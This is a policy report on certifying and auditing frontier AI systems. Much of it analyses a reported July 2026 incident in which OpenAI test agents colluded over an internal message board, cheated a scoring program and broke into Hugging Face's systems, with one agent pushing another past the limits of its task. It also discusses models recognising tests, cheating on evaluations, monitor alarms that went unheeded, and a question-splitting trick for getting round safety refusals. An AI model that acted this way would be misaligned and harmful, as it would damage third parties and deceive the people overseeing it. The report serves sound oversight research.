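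TechNet warned that state-by-state rules would conflict and cited a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing frameworks and to accept equivalent audits where it can, which should reduce duplication. A federal licence that every state recognised would reduce it further, but Congress would have to pass a law to create one.

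### How thorough an audit is

"Independent audit" can mean a week of reading documents or a permanent team inside a developer's offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and more than two dozen colleagues, proposes four AI assurance levels to distinguish between such audits. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the best outside tests that developers already allow. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access to the company and rely less on its word. At level 4, verification would be continuous and would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors, which might make it strong enough to support a treaty between countries that distrusted each other.

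Brundage and his colleagues recommended level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. By this scale, TÜV's audits of PIP gave low assurance, because they depended heavily on what PIP chose to show. An AI developer that submitted one model for audit and sold another could probably also pass a level 1 audit.

The levels describe how strong the evidence is, and a model could turn out to be dangerous at any level. A thorough audit that finds serious problems gives more assurance about its findings than a brief one that finds none. California could use the scale without new legislation if its criteria for IVOs asked them to state the level of each audit. Customers and courts could then see how much checking an auditor had done before signing. The scale would also help with the shortage of auditors, since a state could save its few best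 teams for the models that warranted level 2.

### Insurance instead of auditors

Insurers could do some of the work of verifiers and licensors if the law required frontier developers to carry liability insurance. They would examine each developer before setting its premium. An insurer that misses a danger has to pay the claim, as the fire insurers behind UL did, while an auditor may still keep its fee.

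Suppose an insurer sells a developer $2 billion of cover and estimates a 1 per cent chance each year of paying out in full. Its expected loss is $20 million a year. If testing would lead the developer to fix a weakness and halve the risk, the insurer's expected loss would fall by $10 million a year, so it could profitably spend several million on the testing. The insurer would want evaluators to find problems, even if it hired the same ones that developers hire now.

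There are several difficulties with relying on insurers:

- An insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. If the model could cause $100 billion of damage, the insurer in this example would still take only as much care as a $2 billion loss justified.
- Fire insurers had records of thousands of fires. Insurers have little comparable data on AI catastrophes, so one may charge far too little without knowing it. Because large claims would be rare, it could also collect premiums for years before the mistake showed.
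- Insurers only care about harm for which a developer is liable. In the week of the November report, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyber attacks by its agents, as CalMatters reported. Until courts decide such cases, insurers will have trouble estimating what developers might owe.

Insurance is therefore a better check on moderate, fairly frequent harms, such as data breaches, than on the catastrophes that AI safety institutes mainly study. It would also fit SB 813 quite well, because an insurer could require an audit by an IVO as a condition of cover. That would give developers a new reason to hire an IVO, replacing the one they lost when the legislature dropped the legal defence.

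### Licensing verifiers or being one

An institute that licensed verifiers could cover far more of the industry than one that tested every model itself. NIST's few reviewers already cover the work of many private laboratories that test cryptography, though testing AI takes more labour. The institute would not have to decide whether each model was safe, so it would have less reason to defend a model after something went wrong.

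An AI safety institute would also judge verifiers better than a general-purpose agency could. California's Government Operations Agency does not test AI systems, so it will have to rely on consultants and working groups to judge applicants' methods. Staff at AISI and the American centre have experience trying to get around safeguards. They could plant weaknesses for applicants to find, which would reveal more than a 500-word description of each applicant's services.

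But an institute could lose this advantage if it stopped testing. Its staff would soon fall behind the firms they licensed, and some would leave to join them. The institute should keep evaluating a sample of models to maintain its skills and check the verifiers' results. It should also keep any tests that depend on classified information, such as some of those for biological weapons, because a private firm may not be able to get or protect that information. The discussion draft in Congress would let the federal centre combine licensing with its own evaluations. The international rule bars an accreditor from offering the services it accredits, which is a reason for the centre to do those evaluations without charge and never present them as a substitute for a verifier's audit.

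Licensing would also change an institute's role. AISI works through voluntary agreements, but a licensor needs legal power to demand a verifier's files and put it out of business. Those powers would apply only to verifiers, so developers might remain as open with the institute as they are now. But they would have a new reason for caution if the institute passed audit results to prosecutors, as it would under the draft.

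The shortage of assessors weakens the case for licensing, because a threat to revoke a licence means little if nobody else can take over the work. Until there are more assessors, an institute will be a more credible licensor if it can do assessments itself.

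## What would change if a national AI institute issued certificates

Britain's AISI already does much of the testing a certifier would need to do. By August 2026 it had evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, some before release. It has not certified any of them, and its staff have explained why.

### The institute's view of certification

When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be responsible for any decision to release a model. The following year, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system was safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, still held this view in January 2025, when he told TIME for *Inside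 the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* that evaluations could not "confidently rule out all risks" and that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could only happen inside the developers' laboratories.

They object to certifying that a model is safe, which is more than most certifiers claim. UL, for example, certifies that an iron meets a written standard. AISI could in principle certify something similarly narrow, such as that a model's safeguards withstood a stated set of attacks, but somebody would first have to decide which attacks were enough for a certificate.

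The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since moved closer to writing such standards. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models that July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described plans to help establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It also warned that risks were now appearing earlier, during development. A certificate issued just before release would therefore come too late for some of them.

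Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty AI, argued for this emphasis on standards in February 2024. He told *The Guardian* that AISI could become responsible for examining a large number of models and build up a backlog. He wanted it to set testing standards that other governments and companies could follow, "rather than trying to do everything itself". AISI acknowledged the same month that it could not test every released model and said it would concentrate on the most advanced ones.

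Warner's company had contracts to help AISI test models, and could expect more business if private firms tested to AISI's standards. But NIST's long queue for cryptographic modules suggests he was right to worry about a backlog. A bigger problem with his proposal is that one institute may not know enough to write all the standards. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA he doubted any single evaluator could set them for the whole world.

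### Losing access after a refusal

A developer that gives AISI a model today risks an unwelcome report. If AISI issued certificates, the developer would also risk a formal refusal, which customers and journalists would understand more easily than a technical report. Irving told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

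Suppose a developer thinks AISI's private feedback is worth £2 million and a certificate another £5 million, but expects a public refusal to cost it £50 million in lost sales. It gains from submitting a model only if it puts the chance of passing above about 87 per cent. AISI would then see the models whose developers were most confident and miss some of those that most needed testing. AISI could keep refusals secret, but customers could not then tell a model that had failed from one whose developer had never applied.

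A certifier also needs access to a model for longer, because it has to keep checking the model after certifying it. If the developer stopped cooperating, AISI would have to suspend the certificate or leave it in place without knowing whether the current version still qualified.

An institute can quickly lose access to a developer's models. In April 2026 AISI was the only body outside the United States that could assess the safety of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and within a week it publicly warned that the model could hack into critical infrastructure. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside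 the United States had the model. He pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. A senior official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

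The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, then announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name the others. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

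The dispute shows that a certifier could lose access for reasons unrelated to its own decisions. It is weak evidence that a developer would retaliate over a refused certificate, because none of these accounts suggests that Anthropic or the White House was punishing AISI for its findings.

Parliament could give AISI a legal right of access by making its tests a condition of offering a frontier model in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* contrasts AI with medicines, where regulators compel companies to supply evidence that their products are safe and effective. Under a similar law, a developer that withheld a model from AISI would lose its British customers, so AISI would depend less on developers' goodwill.

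Such a law would work best on companies with staff and assets in Britain, such as Google DeepMind. It would be weakest when the US government forbade a company to share a model, as it did earlier in 2026 when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company under such an order could not comply with a British access law, and Britain could only keep the model off its own market. Criminals abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital. A regulator would also have to enforce the ban on untested models, so somebody would need a supervisor's powers even if AISI did not have them.

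### Helping to repair what it certifies

According to a CEPA article by one of its Google Public Policy Fellows, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them. AISI's staff think of this work as being a "constructive partner" to developers. It may be their most useful work, but certification would restrict it.

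Like the EU's rules for notified bodies, ISO/IEC 17065 restricts consultancy. A product certifier may tell a client what failed but may not help design the repair. Suppose AISI discovers that a model refuses a dangerous chemistry question but answers when someone splits the question into several harmless-looking parts. AISI could report this as an ordinary test finding, but helping the developer build a filter that reads whole conversations would be consultancy.

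Even a plain report of the failure can spoil the next test. The developer could train the model to refuse the exact prompts in the report and pass a retest that reused them, without fixing the wider weakness. As a certifier, AISI would therefore need new attacks for every retest, and inventing them takes skilled people. AISI already takes a similar precaution when it measures capabilities, by keeping the tasks it uses to draw out a model's abilities separate from those it scores.

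ISO/IEC 17065 applies its ban to every part of the certifier's legal entity, so putting the advisers and the certifiers in separate units of the same government department would still break the rule. The government would have to create another body or give certification to an existing one, and find a second team of specialists. AISI has recruited leading researchers despite paying less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, but doing so twice might be harder.

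The government would also have to decide what the two teams could tell each other. If the advisers could pass on what they learned, a developer would have a reason to hide problems from both. If they couldn't, the certifiers might approve a model that the advisers knew was faulty. Companies face the same choice when they hire separate consultants and auditors, but they can usually find other firms if the arrangement fails. There may be no other public body with AISI's knowledge of how to get around a model's safeguards.

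If AISI had to choose between advising and certifying, the case for continuing to advise would currently be stronger. Repairing GPT-5 removed known dangers before the public could use the model. A certificate would mainly help buyers and regulators check whether such repairs had been made, and they could learn much of this from a published report.

### Pass marks, appeals and liability

The Associated Press reported that on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AISI believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this was not certain. A government can reasonably act on such a warning, but if a certifier were equally unsure about a model, the developer could not tell whether the model had passed.

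In 2024, AISI's staff were already working on something like a pass mark. They wanted to identify capability thresholds, meaning abilities that indicate a potentially severe risk and should trigger protective measures. They planned to link each threshold to a set of tests and define in advance which results would put a model above it. These thresholds would be easier to use for failing a model than for passing one, because a model that stays below a threshold may still have a dangerous ability that the testers failed to draw out.

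A pass mark for safeguards would also have a statistical problem. Suppose the standard allowed attacks to succeed no more than once in 1,000 attempts. Even if no attack succeeded, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts to be 95 per cent confident that the model met the standard, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of resisting all 3,000. AISI's experts usually test each scenario only once when they try to bypass a model's safeguards. Software can make thousands of attempts, but AISI warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed.

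AISI could avoid a single pass mark by publishing graded reports on how thoroughly it tested each model and what it found. Its 2024 plan for three tiers of testing would be a good starting point. The last column in the table below suggests what AISI might report if it found no serious problem.

| Tier | What AISI does | Time needed | Possible statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | One to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting | Quick tests gave no reason to investigate further |
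| Standard | New attacks, more effort to draw out abilities, and some expert testing | One to two weeks of testing | Testers found no significant increase in dangerous abilities over earlier models |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, and sometimes trials that compare people working with and without AI | Several weeks of testing | Experts could not get serious help from this version within the stated time and access |

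Such reports would let AISI keep expressing uncertainty, and would leave a regulator or buyer to decide what risk is acceptable. They would not be certificates in the ISO/IEC sense, because AISI would not be deciding whether the model met a standard. They could also confuse buyers, who might mistake "elevated" for a high mark when it describes only the amount of testing. AISI would have to print its findings next to the tier. It would also have to publish more than it did in January 2025, when TIME reported that it often kept its results private for security and intellectual property reasons.

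Neither a graded report nor a certificate would by itself show that the model AISI tested is the one customers get. In 2023, a few months before it set up AISI, the British government asked developers for their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The developers objected, and the government dropped the request. The two sides agreed instead that government staff would test models on the companies' own servers and that the companies would keep no logs of the tests. The lack of logs makes it harder for a developer to study AISI's questions, but AISI still has to trust the developer to release the same model. AISI could check by repeating a sample of its tests on the public version after release.

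Developers would need a way to challenge a refusal. ISO/IEC 17065 requires that the people who decide an appeal took no part in the original decision. In Britain, a developer could also ask a court to review the decision, but judges would mainly consider whether AISI had acted lawfully and reasonably, and would be reluctant to overrule its scientific judgments. A fair appeal would normally require AISI to show the developer the tests its model had failed. Some of those tests may contain secret information about weapons, and all of them would help the developer prepare its next model for testing. Independent experts with security clearance could examine the tests in private, though a developer might find it hard to accept a decision based on evidence it hadn't seen.

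The possibility of lawsuits would also change AISI's work. TÜV's payments to women with PIP implants show that a certifier can owe compensation to people who were never its clients. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal similarly held that an inspector who had approved a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in it. Parliament could limit AISI's liability, but AISI would then have less financial reason to be careful. A report with plainly stated limits would be easier to defend in court than a certificate that seemed to promise more.

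### Ministers who want investment

AISI's supervisors in government also want Britain to attract AI companies. When Byrne (2026), chair of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI in September, he copied in Narayan, whose post covers both the Cabinet Office and the business department. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham created a Cabinet committee in November to pursue AI's opportunities while managing its risks, and will chair it himself. TIME observed that the British government had reason not to antagonise the heads of AI companies, who could expand or withdraw an industry that ministers hoped would help a struggling economy.

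Ministers can reasonably pursue both aims. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government justified an extra £120 million for AISI in October partly by arguing that Britain would gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats. The aims conflict when a company planning a large British data centre submits a model that ought to fail. A minister could protect the investment by asking AISI's director for more tests until after it is announced, without ordering AISI to pass the model.

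Burnham's government has shown some willingness to publish bad news. On 30 November, at his request, it published on its website a letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026) briefed him on the growing risks. But the prime minister wanted the public to hear that warning, and a certifier would need to be able to publish a refusal even when he didn't want it made public.

Parliament has found it difficult to question AISI promptly. Byrne complained that his committee had asked for a meeting in July, received no confirmation until September, and was then offered a date when its members would be away. This may just have been poor organisation, but it suggests that a certifier would need a firmer duty to answer to MPs.

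An independent board could give AISI more protection, and Britain has used one for a similar conflict over food. The Ministry of Agriculture had to both support farming and protect consumers, and it lost much of the public's trust over its handling of mad cow disease. In 2000 the government gave responsibility for food safety to the Food Standards Agency, which has its own board and a legal power to publish its advice to ministers. An AI certifier could have the same power, a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss, and a budget fixed for several years.

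Issuing certificates would not completely remove political influence over an AI institute. Ministers appoint most of the Food Standards Agency's board, and in 2010 they took nutrition policy in England away from the agency. They could similarly limit which models an AI institute could assess, without interfering with its verdicts.

AISI could also lose some of its access if it were more distant from ministers. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak personally got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to early testing in 2023. Burnham spoke to the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about AI's risks shortly before his November appearance in Parliament. Developers may be less eager to help an independent board that cannot offer them a prime minister's attention. A legal right of access would therefore matter more if AISI were independent.

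### A French certifier and a Singaporean accreditor

France's national AI institute includes a certifier, though the institute itself does not certify frontier models. The government set up INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025 as a partnership of existing public bodies, without creating a new legal entity. Its members include LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, and ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which already certifies security products.

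LNE assesses how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI systems. It uses its own standard, published in 2021, and the company pays for the assessment. Companies that meet the requirements receive a certificate, and the consultancy Axionable was among the first to get one. Like the management-system certificates that AI developers already hold, LNE's certificate covers the company's processes and not the behaviour of a particular model.

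The French arrangement deals with some of the problems AISI would face. LNE can certify in its own name while INESIA's other members do research, so the whole institute does not have to become a certifier. LNE also handles medical-device certification through a separate company, GMED, which is the sort of legal separation AISI would need between advice and certification. Unlike AISI, however, LNE depends on applicants' fees for this work.

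Singapore chose to assess the firms that test AI products. In May 2026 the minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced an AI Tester Accreditation Programme, to start by the third quarter of the year. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), would accredit private firms that try to make AI products break their safety rules. The programme is separate from Singapore's AI safety institute, which is based at a university.

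The foundation would check a firm's technical competence against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit for testing applications built on large language models. The kit, published in January 2026, describes five main risks, the tests to run for each, and how to interpret the results. The foundation would also look at a firm's standing, finances and readiness to do the work. Firms would pay no application or accreditation fees.

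| | AISI | LNE | AI Verify Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Frontier models | Companies' processes for making and maintaining AI | Private firms that test AI products |
| Document used | Its own tests, with no published pass mark | Its own 2021 certification standard | Guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The company seeking the certificate | No charge to the testing firm |
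| What it issues | Reports and private feedback | Process certificates | Accreditations, none yet when Teo announced the programme |

Seven firms had expressed interest by May, including the accountants PwC and Ernst & Young and smaller specialists such as Advai and Vulcan. Vulcan's co-founder, Alex Leung, said many testers only ran public datasets or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He thought a proper test had to consider the product's purpose, the tools connected to it and the threats it would face. Leung's company would benefit if customers distrusted cheaper tests, but he is right that a chatbot with access to bank accounts needs different tests from one that only answers questions about opening hours.

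Free accreditation should help small firms take part, whereas the fees for California's registry could be high. But companies will still hire and pay the accredited testers and can choose a different one next time, so the foundation will have to watch for the leniency that economists found in Gujarat. IMDA also faces a problem like the British ministers', since it both promotes and regulates Singapore's digital industries.

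AISI could adopt Singapore's approach without passing or failing any model by writing a testing guide as part of the role that Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose for it. Singapore's guide covers finished applications, whose purpose a tester can usually identify. AISI's guide would have to cover models that customers can use for almost anything, and AISI would have to revise it regularly as its researchers found new ways around the models' safeguards.

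## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and the certification of interacting agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its systems. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries, divided up tasks and encouraged each other. AI safety institutes mostly test one model at a time, which would probably have missed much of this behaviour.

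### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI measured how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Tens of thousands of agents each worked on their own task. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

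The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check their method, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

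Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July.

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates that they could examine. There were too many records to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They said they might not have noticed if the model had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanation of why the agents in the attack acted as they did.

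### What a certificate would have covered

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A certificate required only before a model is sold would not have applied to it. The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public. OpenAI had turned off the model's filters against dangerous hacking requests for these tests, whereas a certificate for the public version would have covered the model with its filters on.

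In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI also found that using the software and standing instructions from its coding product could cut a model's tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1 per cent of the earlier level. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and the result needs independent confirmation. If it is right, the same model could deserve to pass in one setup and fail in another, so a buyer would learn very little from a certificate that named only the model.

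Even a certificate for the exact setup could have missed how the agents' messages affected each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that noted in its recorded reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Someone testing the first agent alone could have seen it stop and passed it.

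*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of single agents cannot predict such hazards. Suppose one agent can read a company's confidential files but cannot contact anyone outside, and another can send email but cannot open the files. Each is safe alone, but together they can leak the files if they can exchange messages.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) makes a more general mathematical argument. It describes an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent is safe, a certifier must know whether the first program will finish. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no single method can answer that question for every program. The paper adds that agents proven safe individually can still be unsafe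 together.

Their proof rules out a perfect certifier for all possible agents. A certifier can still get useful evidence about a particular agent, and UL never claimed that its mark made a fire impossible. If an agent's memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but Franco and Gershenson show that doing so can take an impractical amount of computing. A certifier of agents will therefore have to rely on samples, as UL does.

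### Thirty thousand clean trials

The calculation that gave 3,000 clean attempts as the requirement for a limit of 1 in 1,000 also applies to how often an agent does something seriously wrong, such as deleting a customer's records. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper limit for *p* of roughly 3/*n*.

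To show that an agent fails no more than once in 10,000 tasks, the certifier needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the agent fails once, the certifier needs about 47,000 trials in total. Running this many trials is practical for a task that software can set and mark in a minute, but not for one that takes an agent several days to complete and an expert several hours to assess.

A company could then run 1,000 of these agents, each doing 100 tasks a day, for a total of 100,000 tasks a day. If 1 task in 10,000 failed seriously, the company should expect 10 serious failures a day, or about 3,650 a year, from agents that met the standard. The true rate might be much lower, since a perfect agent would also complete 30,000 trials without a failure. But to be 95 per cent confident of no more than one failure a year on average, the certifier would need about 110 million clean trials.

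Whether 10 failures a day is acceptable depends on the consequences. A shop can refund 10 wrong orders, but a power company might not be able to tolerate one wrong command to a substation, and would need a safeguard that caught the error whatever the agent did.

### One flaw in a thousand copies

These figures are averages, which may not show how many agents fail together. At 100 tasks a day and one failure in 10,000 tasks, each agent has about a 1 per cent chance of failing on any day. The table compares 1,000 agents that fail independently with 1,000 copies that share a single flaw. In the second case, something triggers the flaw on one day in a hundred and every copy fails, while on other days none do.

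| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents failing per day | 10 | 10 |
| Most days | Between 4 and 16 agents fail | No agents fail |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail on a given day | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance of at least one such day in a year | Practically zero | 97% |

Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes. But even if the shared flaw caused only a tenth of all failures and the rest were independent, there would still be about a 31 per cent chance each year of a day on which every agent failed.

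*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, cites the concern that agents built from the same components may share weaknesses. It found only six papers that connected the two fields when addressing the collective safety of AI systems.

The July attack had a shared trigger of this kind. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 per cent) of the 898 tasks in the test, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many copies of the same model met the same sort of obstacle and responded in similar ways.

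A shared flaw also undermines the certifier's 30,000 trials, because the 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the flaw appears only when a task is impossible, and every task in the laboratory has a solution, none of the 30,000 trials will reveal it. More trials of the same kind would not help, so the certifier would need to test under varied conditions, including some that the developer would not have chosen.

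Messages between agents add a danger that the table leaves out. Suppose each agent that joins an attack persuades 0.8 others on average. An attack started by one agent would then involve about five agents in total before the spread died out. If each persuaded 1.2 others, the number could keep growing until there were no agents left to recruit. A small change in how readily agents trust each other could therefore turn a minor incident into a large one, and testing a single agent cannot measure this effect.

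### Tests that a model can recognise

Both calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in use, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company installed software that detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as steering-wheel movement, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had certified the models sold in the United States.

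Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel cars without a proper explanation. The regulators' refusal to certify the cars helped expose the fraud, but only because the researchers had first measured the cars outside the laboratory.

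AI models may also recognise tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who warned that developers were losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believed nobody was watching. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected tests, but a model may learn to tell tests from real work during training without anyone intending it. An honest developer might not know that its model behaves differently under test, so auditing the company's records would not reveal it.

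METR (2026) saw signs of this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, shortly before the attack. The model often reasoned about the test it was taking, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

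- If METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the estimate was 11.3 hours.
- If it left out the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a standard required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 48 hours, the same test results could place GPT-5.6 Sol above or below that threshold. If the standard adopted METR's usual practice, two laboratories might agree. But in a test for dangerous abilities, that rule would make a model look less capable the more it cheated, even when the cheating required hacking skill.

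METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of long-term goals. That makes deliberate, lasting deception of certifiers less likely for now, but test results could still be inaccurate.

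Evaluators also have little time to look for hidden behaviour. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, although 20 are often necessary according to an evaluators' standard.

A certified agent can become dangerous without any modification if another company's agent starts sending it messages. NIST's certificates for cryptographic modules cover a fixed version, and the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Neither rule would clearly require anyone to reassess the agent, because its provider has changed nothing.

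### Certifying the whole deployment

A certifier could respond by assessing a deployment instead of a model. The certificate would name the model, its instructions, the tools and data it can use, the number of copies and the safeguards around them. OpenAI's finding about its production software supports this approach, because the setup appeared to matter as much as the model.

Deployments far outnumber models, and companies change them constantly. A certifier could approve a range of settings in advance, as a kettle's certificate can list several model numbers, and the developer's software could block settings outside that range.

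*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) proposes a procedure for certifying groups of agents that is tied to the exact model version tested. It lists things that would undermine the procedure's conclusion, including model updates, changed instructions, collusion and hidden communication between agents. An operator can report an update or a new instruction, but not hidden communication it hasn't noticed. When OpenAI's managers investigated an outage in early July, they did not grasp the importance of the message board.

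### Monitoring and incident reports

Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the four assurance levels, want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the main assumptions behind them stop being true. Under their proposal, auditors would combine periodic assessments with automated monitoring and reviews after serious incidents. A certifier could make similar arrangements a condition of its certificate.

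OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the attack, so the claim does not show how well the monitor would detect something new.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using an internal service to communicate. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own report showed that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

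For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A certifier could write that rule into its standard and test it with unannounced drills. Following the rule at scale would take a lot of work. If agents did 100,000 tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, checking the 100 false alarms at 30 minutes each would take 50 staff hours a day, and tired staff might start dismissing alarms too quickly.

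Incident reports would help the certifier decide whether to suspend a certificate and what to add to its standard, though they would not stop an attack already under way. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents, including whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fix would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so the certificate should require the developer to submit a short factual report almost immediately and preserve its records for the investigation.

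### Testing agents in groups

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. Question-and-answer tests generally miss group failures, which take time to develop.

An experiment by a company that develops AI agents shows what such a test might reveal. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each of four towns used a different model for all its agents, and the fifth used a mixture. The towns had identical roles and starting conditions, but one developed stable self-government and another's whole population collapsed. Agents in the mixed town also behaved differently from agents using the same model in the other towns. Akkil and colleagues conclude that a model certified in isolation may be unsafe among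 others, so certifiers should test representative mixtures.

There was only one town of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and a simulated town is not much like a bank's computer network. But the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, which suggests that a certifier might learn a good deal in about a week. SecureBio had less time than that with Astra.

The number of possible groups is a bigger obstacle. Twenty certified agents can form 190 pairs and 15,504 groups of five, and each changed instruction or added tool creates more cases to test. A certifier would have to test a few common groups and some deliberately difficult ones. It could add an agent to a group that urges the others to break their rules, and measure how many comply. It could also give a group an impossible task and see whether the agents report that it is impossible or cheat.

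Group tests can themselves be dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. A certifier would need stronger isolation than OpenAI had, and someone ready to shut the test down.

### Certifying the places where agents meet

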